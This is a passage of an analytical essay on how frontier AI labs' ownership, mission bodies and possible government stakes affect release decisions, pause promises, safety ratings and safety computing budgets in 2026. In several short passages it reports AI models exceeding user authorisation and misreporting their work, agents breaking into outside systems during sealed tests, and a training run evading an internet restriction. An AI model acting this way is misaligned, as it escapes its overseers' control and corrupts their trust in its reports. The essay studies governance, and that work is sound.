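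Altman's model is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil income and pays residents a yearly dividend. Alaska's fund is worth more than $80 billion and paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025, but the state has fewer than 750,000 people. OpenAI's $43 billion divided among about 340 million Americans comes to roughly $125 each. If the fund kept the shares and paid out 4% of their value each year, each person would get about $5 a year. The payout would be significant only if many companies contributed or the shares rose enormously in value.

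Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger transfer on 1 June 2026, in which a public fund would receive half the equity of the top AI companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). At valuations of $852 billion for OpenAI and about $1.1 trillion for Anthropic, half of both companies would be worth roughly $2,900 per American, or about $115 a year at the same 4%. A forced transfer of that size would probably lower the valuations first. Unless the law also changed the companies' charters, the transfer might not give the fund control either, because Anthropic's ordinary shares cannot outvote its founders and the OpenAI Foundation would still appoint OpenAI's directors.

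The administration had not decided how to structure the stakes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, a new kind of retirement account for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund, according to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the idea. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration. In the autumn, a *TIME* interviewer asked Trump about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

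*Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) points out that no legal mechanism exists for such stakes, and SAN expects that the fund would need an act of Congress. If the government made the transfer compulsory, the Constitution would require it to pay for the property it took. A gift from OpenAI would come partly from a charity. If the OpenAI Foundation still owned 26% of the business, it would bear about $11 billion of the $43 billion, money that it already has to spend for the public's benefit.

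Another objection is that the labs may want something in return. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. This fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, which had reportedly stayed out of the talks. Mint's *U.S. officials discuss taking financial stakes in AI industry* notes that a federal stake would give the companies a stamp of approval from the officials who regulate their models. Altman's wish to include his rivals is some evidence that he isn't seeking special treatment, because OpenAI would be more likely to get it as the only donor. But all the labs could benefit if the government loses money when it regulates them.

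### A revenue share, a stake and a tax

How much a government loses when a lab slows down depends on how the government gets paid. Suppose a lab has annual revenue of 100 and costs of 95, which leaves a profit of 5. The government could take 2% of the revenue, own 10% of the shares, or collect the 21% federal tax on profits. Now suppose the lab delays a release for safety reasons and loses 4 in revenue. Its costs stay the same because it has already committed to pay for computing power and staff.

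| Arrangement | Government's income without the delay | With the delay | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of revenue | 2.00 | 1.92 | 0.08 |
| 10% of profit, through shares | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 21% tax on profit | 1.05 | 0.21 | 0.84 |

With the revenue share, the government receives the most and loses the least from the delay. Revenue falls by only 4%, but profit falls by 80%, and the tax and the shareholder's portion fall with it. At these percentages, the delay would cost the government more under the revenue share than under the tax only if the lab saved more than about 90 cents for each dollar of lost sales. Few labs could save that much, given commitments like Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon.

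The table understates what an owner can lose because it leaves out the share price. If investors value the lab at 20 times its revenue, it is worth 2,000 and the government's tenth is worth 200. (OpenAI's $852 billion valuation was about 65 times its 2025 revenue.) A delay that lowers the share price by 1% costs the government 2 on paper, more than the tax would have brought in all year. The shares may recover if the delay is short. But a government has the most to lose from a delay when it holds shares that it plans to sell or whose value it reports to voters.

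In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million. A 2% revenue share would have paid a government $326 million and raised that loss to about $1 billion. A tax on operating profit would have paid nothing, and neither would a 10% stake, though the stake would have been worth about $110 billion at the offer price in November. A revenue share therefore suits a government that wants dependable income, but it takes cash from a lab that is already losing money.

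### When the owner is also the regulator

Every government that taxes companies has some interest in their profits. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that governments regulate AI companies that they may also depend on for investments and taxes. A stake concentrates that interest in a few companies. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, compared the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams, CBS News reported. Such a government might help the companies it partly owns and hold back their competitors.

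Lutnick's two roles in June 2026 show how this could happen. While he was arguing for a fund that would hold shares in AI companies, the administration placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Trump gave him the lead on them. If the government had owned part of OpenAI but none of Anthropic, the controls could have raised the value of its stake by sending customers to OpenAI. Even if the controls were justified, Anthropic would have had good reason to doubt the government's motive.

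Altman's plan for equal contributions would largely remove the favouritism, since the government would own 5% of each lab and gain little if one took customers from another. But it would still lose if all the labs slowed down together, as they would under a rule that makes every lab wait for safety tests.

A government that counts all the consequences should not let its financial return decide whether it supports a risky release. If it owned 5% of the hypothetical $100 billion lab, it would receive $100 million of the extra $2 billion from the release, against an expected loss of $50 million from the 1% chance of losing its $5 billion stake. It would come out $50 million ahead as a shareholder, while its citizens faced an expected harm of $5 billion. But the gain would appear in this year's accounts, and any accident might happen under another government. For a foreign state such as the UAE,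 most of the harm might also fall outside its borders, which would make its incentives much like a private investor's.

Having different people manage the shares and regulate the labs would help, as would holding shares without votes. Washington has so far done little to separate the two roles. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations told the *Wall Street Journal* that the portfolio had "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer". Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections, and DeHaven expects them to investigate the stakes. Some Democrats have complained that nothing stops the government's shareholdings from influencing its decisions on permits and other regulation.

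The government also doesn't need shares to influence a company. The White House pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive in November 2026, and it restricted Anthropic's models, without owning stock in either company. If it wanted a formal veto, it could copy its 2025 agreement with U.S. Steel, which gave it a "golden share" with a veto over plant closures and some other corporate decisions but no part of the profits. A similar share in a lab could let the government block a release without losing money, though officials could also use the veto for purposes unrelated to safety.

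## Do these structures change safety commitments and release decisions?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models they could have sold more widely. Meta and Google also held models back, though neither has a mission body (a nonprofit or trust that chooses directors). No public record shows the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's Trust stopping a release that managers wanted. Both companies also weakened an earlier promise to pause if a model became too dangerous, and neither body prevented this. The two companies lead the best-known safety ranking, with Google DeepMind close behind.

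### What would count as evidence?

The best evidence that these structures change decisions would be a decision that cost the company money, that its managers would not have made on their own, and that the mission body demonstrably caused. Most announcements show only that a decision cost the company money, and some don't show that.

Suppose the invented lab gives up the $2 billion it could have earned from its release. The public couldn't tell from the announcement whether the mission body had changed the decision. The managers may have found a fault that would have driven customers away, in which case the mission body made no difference, even if it approved. Or they may have wanted to go ahead until the directors chosen by the trustees outvoted them.

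The firing of Sam Altman in 2023 comes closest to showing that these structures can change safety or release decisions. OpenAI's directors acted against the wishes of nearly all its employees and put a great deal of investors' money at risk. But they agreed to reinstate him within five days, and the decision concerned the chief executive rather than the release of a model.

This test will miss some influence. Managers who expect a committee to refuse a model may never propose releasing it, and a trustee's awkward question in a private meeting may lead to another month of testing. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want labs to publish how many decisions changed after someone challenged them, which they find more informative than the number of halted releases. If nobody has ever used or tested a power to stop a system, they call that power "a claim, not a fact".

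Comparing the labs is a poor substitute for such records because there are only five, and the founders of the two with mission bodies already worried about AI. That worry could explain both the structures and the cautious decisions. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, faced a similar problem in comparing six ways of governing AI, from court rules on sentencing software to the voluntary commitments of frontier labs. The most capable systems in his sample also had the weakest institutions, so he could not tell whether capability or weak institutions caused the trouble. He concluded that six cases can suggest patterns but cannot establish causes.

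Following one lab through a change of structure works a little better than comparing different labs, because its founders and market stay roughly the same. But other things still change at the same time. For example, when Anthropic's Trust appointees gained their board majority in spring 2026, the company was also dealing with its most dangerous model so far.

### The decisions of 2026

| Company | Structure | Decision | Who took it, as far as is known | Recorded role of the mission body |
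|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | Early 2026: refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model | Management | None known |
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | April: released Claude Mythos Preview to only a few organisations | Management | Trustees reportedly encouraged it |
| OpenAI | PBC under nonprofit control | August: paused parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra | Management | None known |
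| OpenAI | PBC under nonprofit control | September: paused training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Management | None known |
| OpenAI | PBC under nonprofit control | September: shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Management | None known |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Delayed its Muse model | Management | Has no such body |
| Google | Ordinary corporation | September: restricted first access to Gemini 4 Argon | Management | Has no such body |

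Mythos is the only case in which a mission body reportedly took part. Anthropic gave the model only to a handful of trusted organisations because it could expose software weaknesses to attackers, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, sometimes for less than $50 a run.

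If the trustees encouraged the restricted release, they knew about the decision beforehand and favored caution, which is some evidence that the Trust's advisory role works. But nothing suggests that the managers needed persuading, and the trustees could only advise, because the release came about a week before the Trust's appointees became a majority of the board. The restriction was also commercially attractive. Attackers using Mythos could have broken into the systems of Anthropic's own customers. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) also notes that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous.

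Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's demand has the clearest cost. The company lost the contract over its objections to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, according to the Future of Life Institute. An ordinary board might have settled for the money. Yet management took this decision itself and no account credits the trustees with it, so it is better evidence about Anthropic's founders than about the Trust. (The same index criticises other military work that Anthropic did accept.)

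OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex the following month. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and gave a false account of what it had done. At first, the decision looks like a clear case of a company giving up a planned launch for safety. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," said Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems (Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

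Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains the trade-off Jain had in mind. The new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task got hard, but OpenAI had to choose between more persistence and staying within bounds. A board that cared only about money could have made the same choice. A business that lets software work unattended for hours does not want it to exceed its instructions and then misreport the results, and OpenAI gave up only an upgrade, since it could still sell its main product, GPT-6 Astra.

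Meta and Google provide the comparison. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta delayed Muse over safety and security concerns, while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). He controls Meta's votes, so no director or trustee could have forced the delay on him. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted access (Business Today, *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, 2026). That is weaker evidence of caution, because companies also restrict new models to save computing power or to serve their largest customers first.

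A lab can therefore hold back a model without having a mission body. Mission bodies may still lead labs to hold back more, since OpenAI stopped training as well as releases and neither Meta nor Google has announced anything similar. But OpenAI also had more to fix, because its agents had broken into another company's systems that summer during tests that were supposed to be sealed off.

### Has OpenAI's safety committee used its power?

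The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, and it is the main reason to expect OpenAI to behave differently from Meta. OpenAI says managers brief the committee on the safety tests of every major model. Zico Kolter, its chair, told the Associated Press in late 2025 that it deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", which could include chatbots that damage people's mental health or help someone build a weapon (Fortune (2025)).

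It is confidential whether the committee has ever stopped anything. Kolter declined to say, according to *Who Is Zico Kolter*, a profile on a small technology website. Since then, no published account has credited the committee with halting, delaying or changing a release. Rai and Mint both rely on Jain, who works for the company, to explain why GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved, and neither mentions the committee.

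The committee's silence has several possible explanations. Managers may have accepted its objections in private, staff may have stopped every doubtful model before it reached the committee, or the committee may have approved whatever managers put in front of it.

In an emergency, staff will nearly always act first. When a model in training got around a restriction on internet access on 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, Mint reported. Directors with other jobs cannot respond that quickly, but they have time to weigh in on less urgent questions, such as how long a pause should last or which safeguards a new model needs before release.

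OpenAI faced such a question at the start of that month. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, with extra safeguards. Neither the committee nor the company has publicly said that the committee demanded any of them.

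The committee also depends on what staff understand. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Managers could not have briefed the committee on the danger before they recognised it.

Paul Christiano joined the committee in early September and also attends meetings of OpenAI Group's board as a non-voting observer, according to Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. Within three weeks, OpenAI had paused its most capable models and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The incident of 20 September and the test results are enough to explain both decisions without his influence, and OpenAI had already paused parts of its Astra work a month before he joined. Christiano's own standard is results that outsiders can check, and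 nobody can yet judge his committee by it.

### Promises to pause

A lab's safety framework is its published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. The early frameworks were supposed to bind the labs before they had a profitable model ready to release. A mission body ought to be good at defending these commitments because it has no financial interest in breaking them.

Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentator's essay, traces that promise through versions of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The second version, in October 2024, replaced some numerical limits with looser descriptions. SaferAI, a nonprofit that grades how AI companies manage risk, then cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, which moved it from "moderate" to "weak". A year later, it cut the score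 again, to 1.7.

The third version took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the promise to pause. Anthropic replaced it with regular risk reports, outside expert review in some cases, and a roadmap of safety goals that it calls ambitious but nonbinding. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The essay notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion that same month.

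The change came seven weeks before the Trust's appointees became a majority of the board, so they could not have voted it down alone. They may already have held three of the six seats. The trustees are not known to have objected publicly. The appointees did not restore the promise during their 38 days in the majority, though that is little time to rewrite a policy. In July the Future of Life Institute was still urging Anthropic to restore the promise.

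The trustees may have agreed with the change. A lab that pauses alone might let a less careful rival take the lead, and someone devoted to humanity's interest could think that would be worse than continuing. A trust replaces profit-seeking directors with ones who want to serve the mission, but the new directors can still conclude that the mission requires keeping up with rivals.

OpenAI's history supports this reading. In April 2025, the company changed its Preparedness Framework so that it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. At that time, the nonprofit's board still had a legal duty to put the mission above profit in every decision. That duty was the strictest any frontier lab has had, and it did not prevent the change.

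OpenAI began rewriting the framework again in August 2026, after the summer's break-in and as Astra approached the Critical level. The timing invites suspicion, but OpenAI did add at least one resource-intensive safeguard, a monitoring system that uses about 20% extra computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A month earlier, the Future of Life Institute had found weaknesses including that OpenAI's leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews test results.

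Google DeepMind and Meta have retreated as well. All four companies have weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own when a model approaches a danger threshold, and some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put anything durable in its place. Only two of the four companies have mission bodies, so competition explains the retreat much better than ownership.

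### Would Anthropic slow down alone?

Anthropic has called for the industry to slow down without committing to do so alone. In June 2026, days after it confidentially filed to go public, it suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its peers around the world agreed and someone could enforce the deal, Bloomberg reported. OpenAI made a similar appeal. The Future of Life Institute observed that the proposals did not settle what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

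The October prospectus kept the condition. By thezvi's reading, hosting embedded evaluators (outside testers with the same access as employees) is the only step Anthropic will take regardless of what its rivals do. The prospectus also makes AI that improves AI the core of the business plan and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to build such AI.

On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei sounded much firmer. "We will pace the training and deployment of AI systems," he wrote, and the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that the systems were safe and under human control. It would not bend "to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times).

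The two statements can both be true. Amodei promised to be sure of each model before going further, while the company declined in its prospectus to hold back the general advance of the technology. A lab can spend two extra months testing a dangerous model while still racing competitors to develop more advanced ones.

Amodei's promise and Anthropic's February policy conflict if a rival is ahead and Anthropic is not yet confident in its own next model. The promise would then require the company to wait, but the policy would not, and Anthropic has told investors in its prospectus that falling behind would damage the business. Amodei did not define the confidence he requires or name anyone outside the company who could judge it. The prospectus is probably the better guide to what Anthropic has bound itself to do, because investors can sue over misleading statements in it. Amodei's promise would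 be more useful if the Trust's directors adopted it as a rule and asked for the evidence before each release.

### Do safety ratings follow structure?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies about twice a year. Its July 2026 assessment uses 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best against fixed standards and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades, counting an A+ as 4.3 points and an F as zero.

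| Company | Mission body | Score | Overall grade | Governance grade | Rank, July 2026 | Rank, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trust | 2.66 | C+ | B | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit | 2.28 | C | C | 2 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | None | 2.01 | C | C- | 3 | 3 |
| Meta | None | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | 4 | 6 |
| Z.ai | None known | 0.88 | D- | F | 5 | 5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | None known | 0.87 | D- | D- | 6 | 8 |
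| xAI | None | 0.65 | F | F | 7 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | None known | 0.47 | F | F | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral | None known | 0.33 | F | F | 9 | Not graded |

The December order of the lower-ranked companies comes from Fortune (2025). Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek are Chinese companies that operate under different laws and have different disclosure habits, so they are poor comparisons for American ownership structures.

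Among the five main labs, the two with mission bodies rank first and second, which would happen by chance one time in ten even if structure had nothing to do with safety. The gaps between the graders' scores give weaker support for an effect of structure. OpenAI, which has a mission body, leads Google DeepMind, which doesn't, by 0.27 points. Google DeepMind leads xAI, which also has no mission body, by 1.36 points, about five times as much.

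Part of the result is also circular, because one indicator is whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. A lab with a mission body gets credit for having one, even if that body has never done anything. The effect is small, since leaving out the whole governance area doesn't change the order of the five labs. Converting the remaining published letter grades back into points gives scores of roughly 2.5, 2.1, 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5. But OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind shrinks to about a tenth of a point, and one reviewer changing their mind could erase it.

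Changes over time are evidence against ownership having a strong effect. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, mostly by publishing a fuller framework, while Zuckerberg's control stayed the same. Anthropic had a C+ before and after its Trust appointees first gained a majority. OpenAI still had a C+ in December 2025, soon after its restructuring, and fell to a C in July 2026 under the same structure.

xAI's fall from fourth to seventh fits the opposite view, since it lost its separate existence to SpaceX in February 2026. However, xAI had given up its public-benefit status long before December 2025, when it still ranked fourth. It also failed to answer the institute's survey for the first time since the first edition, and a company that tells graders less will tend to score lower.

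The index relies on what companies choose to disclose, so it measures openness as well as safety, and the institute says it cannot verify the companies' claims. Some indicators also reflect the institute's own politics. One is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Evidence collection ended before most of the summer's incidents came to light, so the grades don't reflect how the labs handled them.

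The comments under the grades may be more useful than the ranking. The reviewers could not determine which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a release without the executives' consent. At xAI, they found no procedure linking a dangerous test result to a release decision. OpenAI has a committee that can, on paper, halt a release without the executives' consent. That is a structural difference, though nobody outside the company can show that it has changed an outcome.

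### Other explanations

If structure explains little of the labs' conduct, other factors must explain the rest, and leadership is the hardest to separate from structure because the leaders designed the structures. Anthropic's founders wanted both the Trust and a cautious company, and no public dispute between the founders and the trustees has yet shown which side would prevail. Leaders' public statements are a poor guide to their labs' conduct. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that when Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Musk's own lab had received an F two months earlier. Zuckerberg thought an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary but still delayed a model.

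Public incidents explain the timing of OpenAI's decisions far better than ownership does. The safety committee has had the power to halt releases since September 2024, and the current structure dates from October 2025. Neither changed in the summer of 2026, but OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems in July and its Astra model approached the Critical level. The August pause followed within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described it as possibly the first public case of a frontier lab slowing work on a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Ownership may still have affected how strongly the company reacted.

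Incidents at one company also make others more cautious. After OpenAI disclosed its break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. OpenAI's disclosure seems to have been enough to prompt the search, which neither the Trust nor any regulator is reported to have ordered.

Governments provide the clearest cases of an outsider stopping a release that managers wanted. Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, to the public in June. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. The administration lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models at the end of the month, according to NDTV. The Trust would have passed all three parts of the test if it had ordered the same suspension, because Anthropic lost sales,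 its managers had already decided to release the model, and there is no doubt who caused the suspension.

OpenAI, which has a different structure, then had a similar experience. It first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request and opened it to the public on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*). Officials could intervene regardless of who elected either company's directors.

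Laws that apply to every lab will probably make the labs' formal policies more alike. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

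Three bills before Congress would go further and let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model's release. If it passed, Meta's managers would face an outside veto for the first time, and OpenAI's would face one in addition to the veto they already face. A mission body could then affect a release only by being stricter than the regulator. It might have more influence on decisions made before a release licence is needed, such as which models to train and how freely the company's staff and agents may use them before release.

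## Do they change what is spent on safety?

Outsiders cannot yet tell whether a mission body makes a lab spend more on safety. Of the five main labs, only Anthropic is known to have published the share of its research computing that goes to safety, and its figure of about 6% covers a single week in July 2026. OpenAI promised much more in 2023, when its nonprofit board had full control of the company, but reportedly fell far short.

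### Why is the figure hard to obtain?

There is no agreed definition of safety work. Anthropic's 6% includes alignment (getting models to behave as people intend), interpretability (studying how a model works inside) and safety tests, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Much of this work also improves the product. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model exceeded its instructions and misreported what it had done. Fixing those faults would protect the public and give customers a model they could leave to work alone.

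Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would count any computing that makes models more capable as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer. Suppose a lab uses 2% of its research computing to study how its models work inside and 4% to train them to follow instructions more reliably. It could report 6% for safety by counting both, but at most 2% under Dean and Larsen's rule, without any change in how it uses its computing.

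Everyday safeguards raise the same problem. Dean and Larsen put software that checks customers' requests for misuse in its own category, separate from research. OpenAI's new monitoring system uses about 20% extra computing power. Counting such systems could therefore change a lab's safety spending figure more than years of hiring researchers would.

A lab's accounts are not much help in measuring its safety spending, because the same chips can be used for research one day and for serving customers the next. Anthropic's prospectus describes its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how the company decides the split, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

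| Measure | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The full cost, including salaries | Labs rarely report it separately and could relabel ordinary engineering as safety |
| Staff | How many people work mainly on safety | Misses safety work inside product teams, and says nothing about whether staff get the chips they need |
| Computing | How much of its scarcest resource a lab gives up | Undercounts research that depends more on expertise than on chips |
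| Publications | What other researchers can use and check | Misses confidential work and favours labs that publish a lot |

### The promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, who was then on the nonprofit's board, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". The team seemed to be doing well, judging by its staff and publications. It had about 25 people, and in December it published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one.

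But the team was short of computing power. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to about six people familiar with the team, who all said that it never received close to 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between budgets. Executives routinely turned down the team's requests, and the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Tech Brew cites a later *New Yorker* report that the team got about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

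Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their OpenAI shares if they spoke openly. OpenAI did not answer his questions. But when Leike resigned, he said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports the sources' account.

The promise was also vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. One source told Kahn that nobody ever explained how OpenAI would spread the 20% over the four years, so the amount due in the first year could have varied widely depending on how the promise was read.

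| Reading of the promise | Chips for the team in the first year | Chips in the fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in every year | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 5% in every year | 500 | 500 |
| 1% a year for three years, then the rest | 100 | 1,700 |

The reported 1% to 2% would break the promise under the first two readings but not under the last, which would have let OpenAI argue in May 2024 that most of the computing was not yet due. That argument became much weaker when OpenAI disbanded the team that month, ten months into the four years.

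OpenAI later maintained that the promise had always covered safety work across the whole company and that it was still keeping it. The announcement better fits the narrower reading, that the computing was for the new team, because it introduced the two together. If the company's reading is right, outsiders cannot check whether it is keeping the promise, because OpenAI has not published a company-wide figure to compare with the 20%.

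Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had moved the team's researchers into its broader research arm. A reasonable argument for the move is that safety researchers who work beside the people building models may find problems sooner and have more influence on the design. Holmes still thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new arrangement would give safety enough priority. The move also left no separate team whose share of OpenAI's computing anyone could measure.

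If a mission body could protect a safety budget, OpenAI's nonprofit board should have been able to under the strict rules in force at the time. Kahn does not report that the board ever tried to enforce the promise. Executives turned down the team's requests, and Kahn's sources said Mira Murati was one of them. Fried and Reiter count her among OpenAI's more safety-minded leaders.

Sutskever's standing inside the company seems to have mattered more than the board's formal power. Five of Kahn's sources said the team found it harder to get computing power after the failed attempt to fire Sam Altman, when Sutskever stopped coming to work. These sources thought nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. The accounts could both be true if the failed firing made an existing shortage worse.

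### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic reported in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July went to safety work. The share was about 12% for the part of that research that AI systems drove. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic called both figures conservative estimates and noted that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power.

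Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, out of a total computing bill of $8.95 billion. If the 6% share for safety was typical of those months, Anthropic spent roughly $360 million on computing for safety, or 4% of its total computing bill. In the same period, it spent about $3.1 billion on marketing and on fees to the partners who sell Claude. The $360 million leaves out the safety teams' salaries, so it understates total spending on safety.

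Safety research may cost shareholders more than Anthropic spent on it. Anthropic had more demand than it could serve, and each dollar it spent on serving customers brought in almost $7 of revenue. At that average rate, the chips used for safety would have brought in about $2.4 billion in those six months if they had served customers instead. The extra customers would probably have paid less than the average, and a model without safety research would have been harder to sell. Still, a board that cared only about this year's revenue would have been tempted to move some of those chips to serving customers.

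Anthropic kept them on safety work, which is weak evidence that its mission affected the choice, but this does not show whether the Trust had any influence. Anthropic has published no comparable figure from before April 2026, when the Trust's appointees first became a majority of the board, so the share could have been 3% or 10% the year before. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, so the effects of later changes in the board may be easier to study.

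Anthropic's prospectus adds little evidence on safety spending. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, the draft that Reuters reviewed did not disclose how much Anthropic had spent on safety research. In it, Anthropic warned investors that the returns on that spending were unclear and that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. Tom's Hardware lists the main costs in the public version as serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety research would fall within research and development, alongside the work that makes models more capable. thezvi thought that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company selling shares has a reason to do so, and the filing may therefore understate what Anthropic spends on safety.

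In 2026 Anthropic also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. That is about six times as many people as the Superalignment team had, yet the move would barely show in a measure of computing. Anthropic gave up the product work those engineers would have done, but only part of their new work counts as safety spending here. Better security makes a dangerous model harder to steal, while reliability mostly means fewer interruptions for paying customers.

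### The Foundation's money and the company's

The OpenAI Foundation can fund safety work itself, separately from OpenAI Group's budget. When Bret Taylor announced the recapitalization in October 2025, he said the Foundation would initially commit $25 billion to health and to "AI resilience", technical work that helps society withstand the risks of AI. The announcement did not specify how the money would be split between the two or who would receive it, so the pledge alone does not show how much will go to AI safety.

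The Foundation's grants are the most direct way in which OpenAI's ownership could raise spending on safety, but they might not change what happens inside the company. If the Foundation gave a university $100 million to study how models deceive people, OpenAI Group's own safety teams would have no more chips, and the university might lack access to the newest models. OpenAI Group could also cut its own research because the Foundation was paying for similar work elsewhere, in which case total spending would rise by less than the grant.

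### What would settle the question?

Neither Google DeepMind nor Meta is known to have published a figure like Anthropic's, so a comparison with them has to rely on staff lists and papers, which are weak evidence. Google DeepMind is a large research organisation that publishes on many subjects, so a long list of safety papers might reflect its size more than its priorities. At Meta, someone who works on keeping a chatbot from harming teenagers may be in a product team and appear on no list of safety researchers. Differences in how the labs organise and publish their work could easily hide any effect of ownership.

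Dean and Larsen propose a better source, called Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. A lab would record who ran each job, on which chips, for how long and for what purpose. It would sort the jobs into categories, such as serving customers and capabilities research, and could publish the totals every two weeks. An independent auditor would check them, and the lab would describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects it had not counted as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen want these reports to carry legal liability eventually, for example by being part of a company's financial disclosures.

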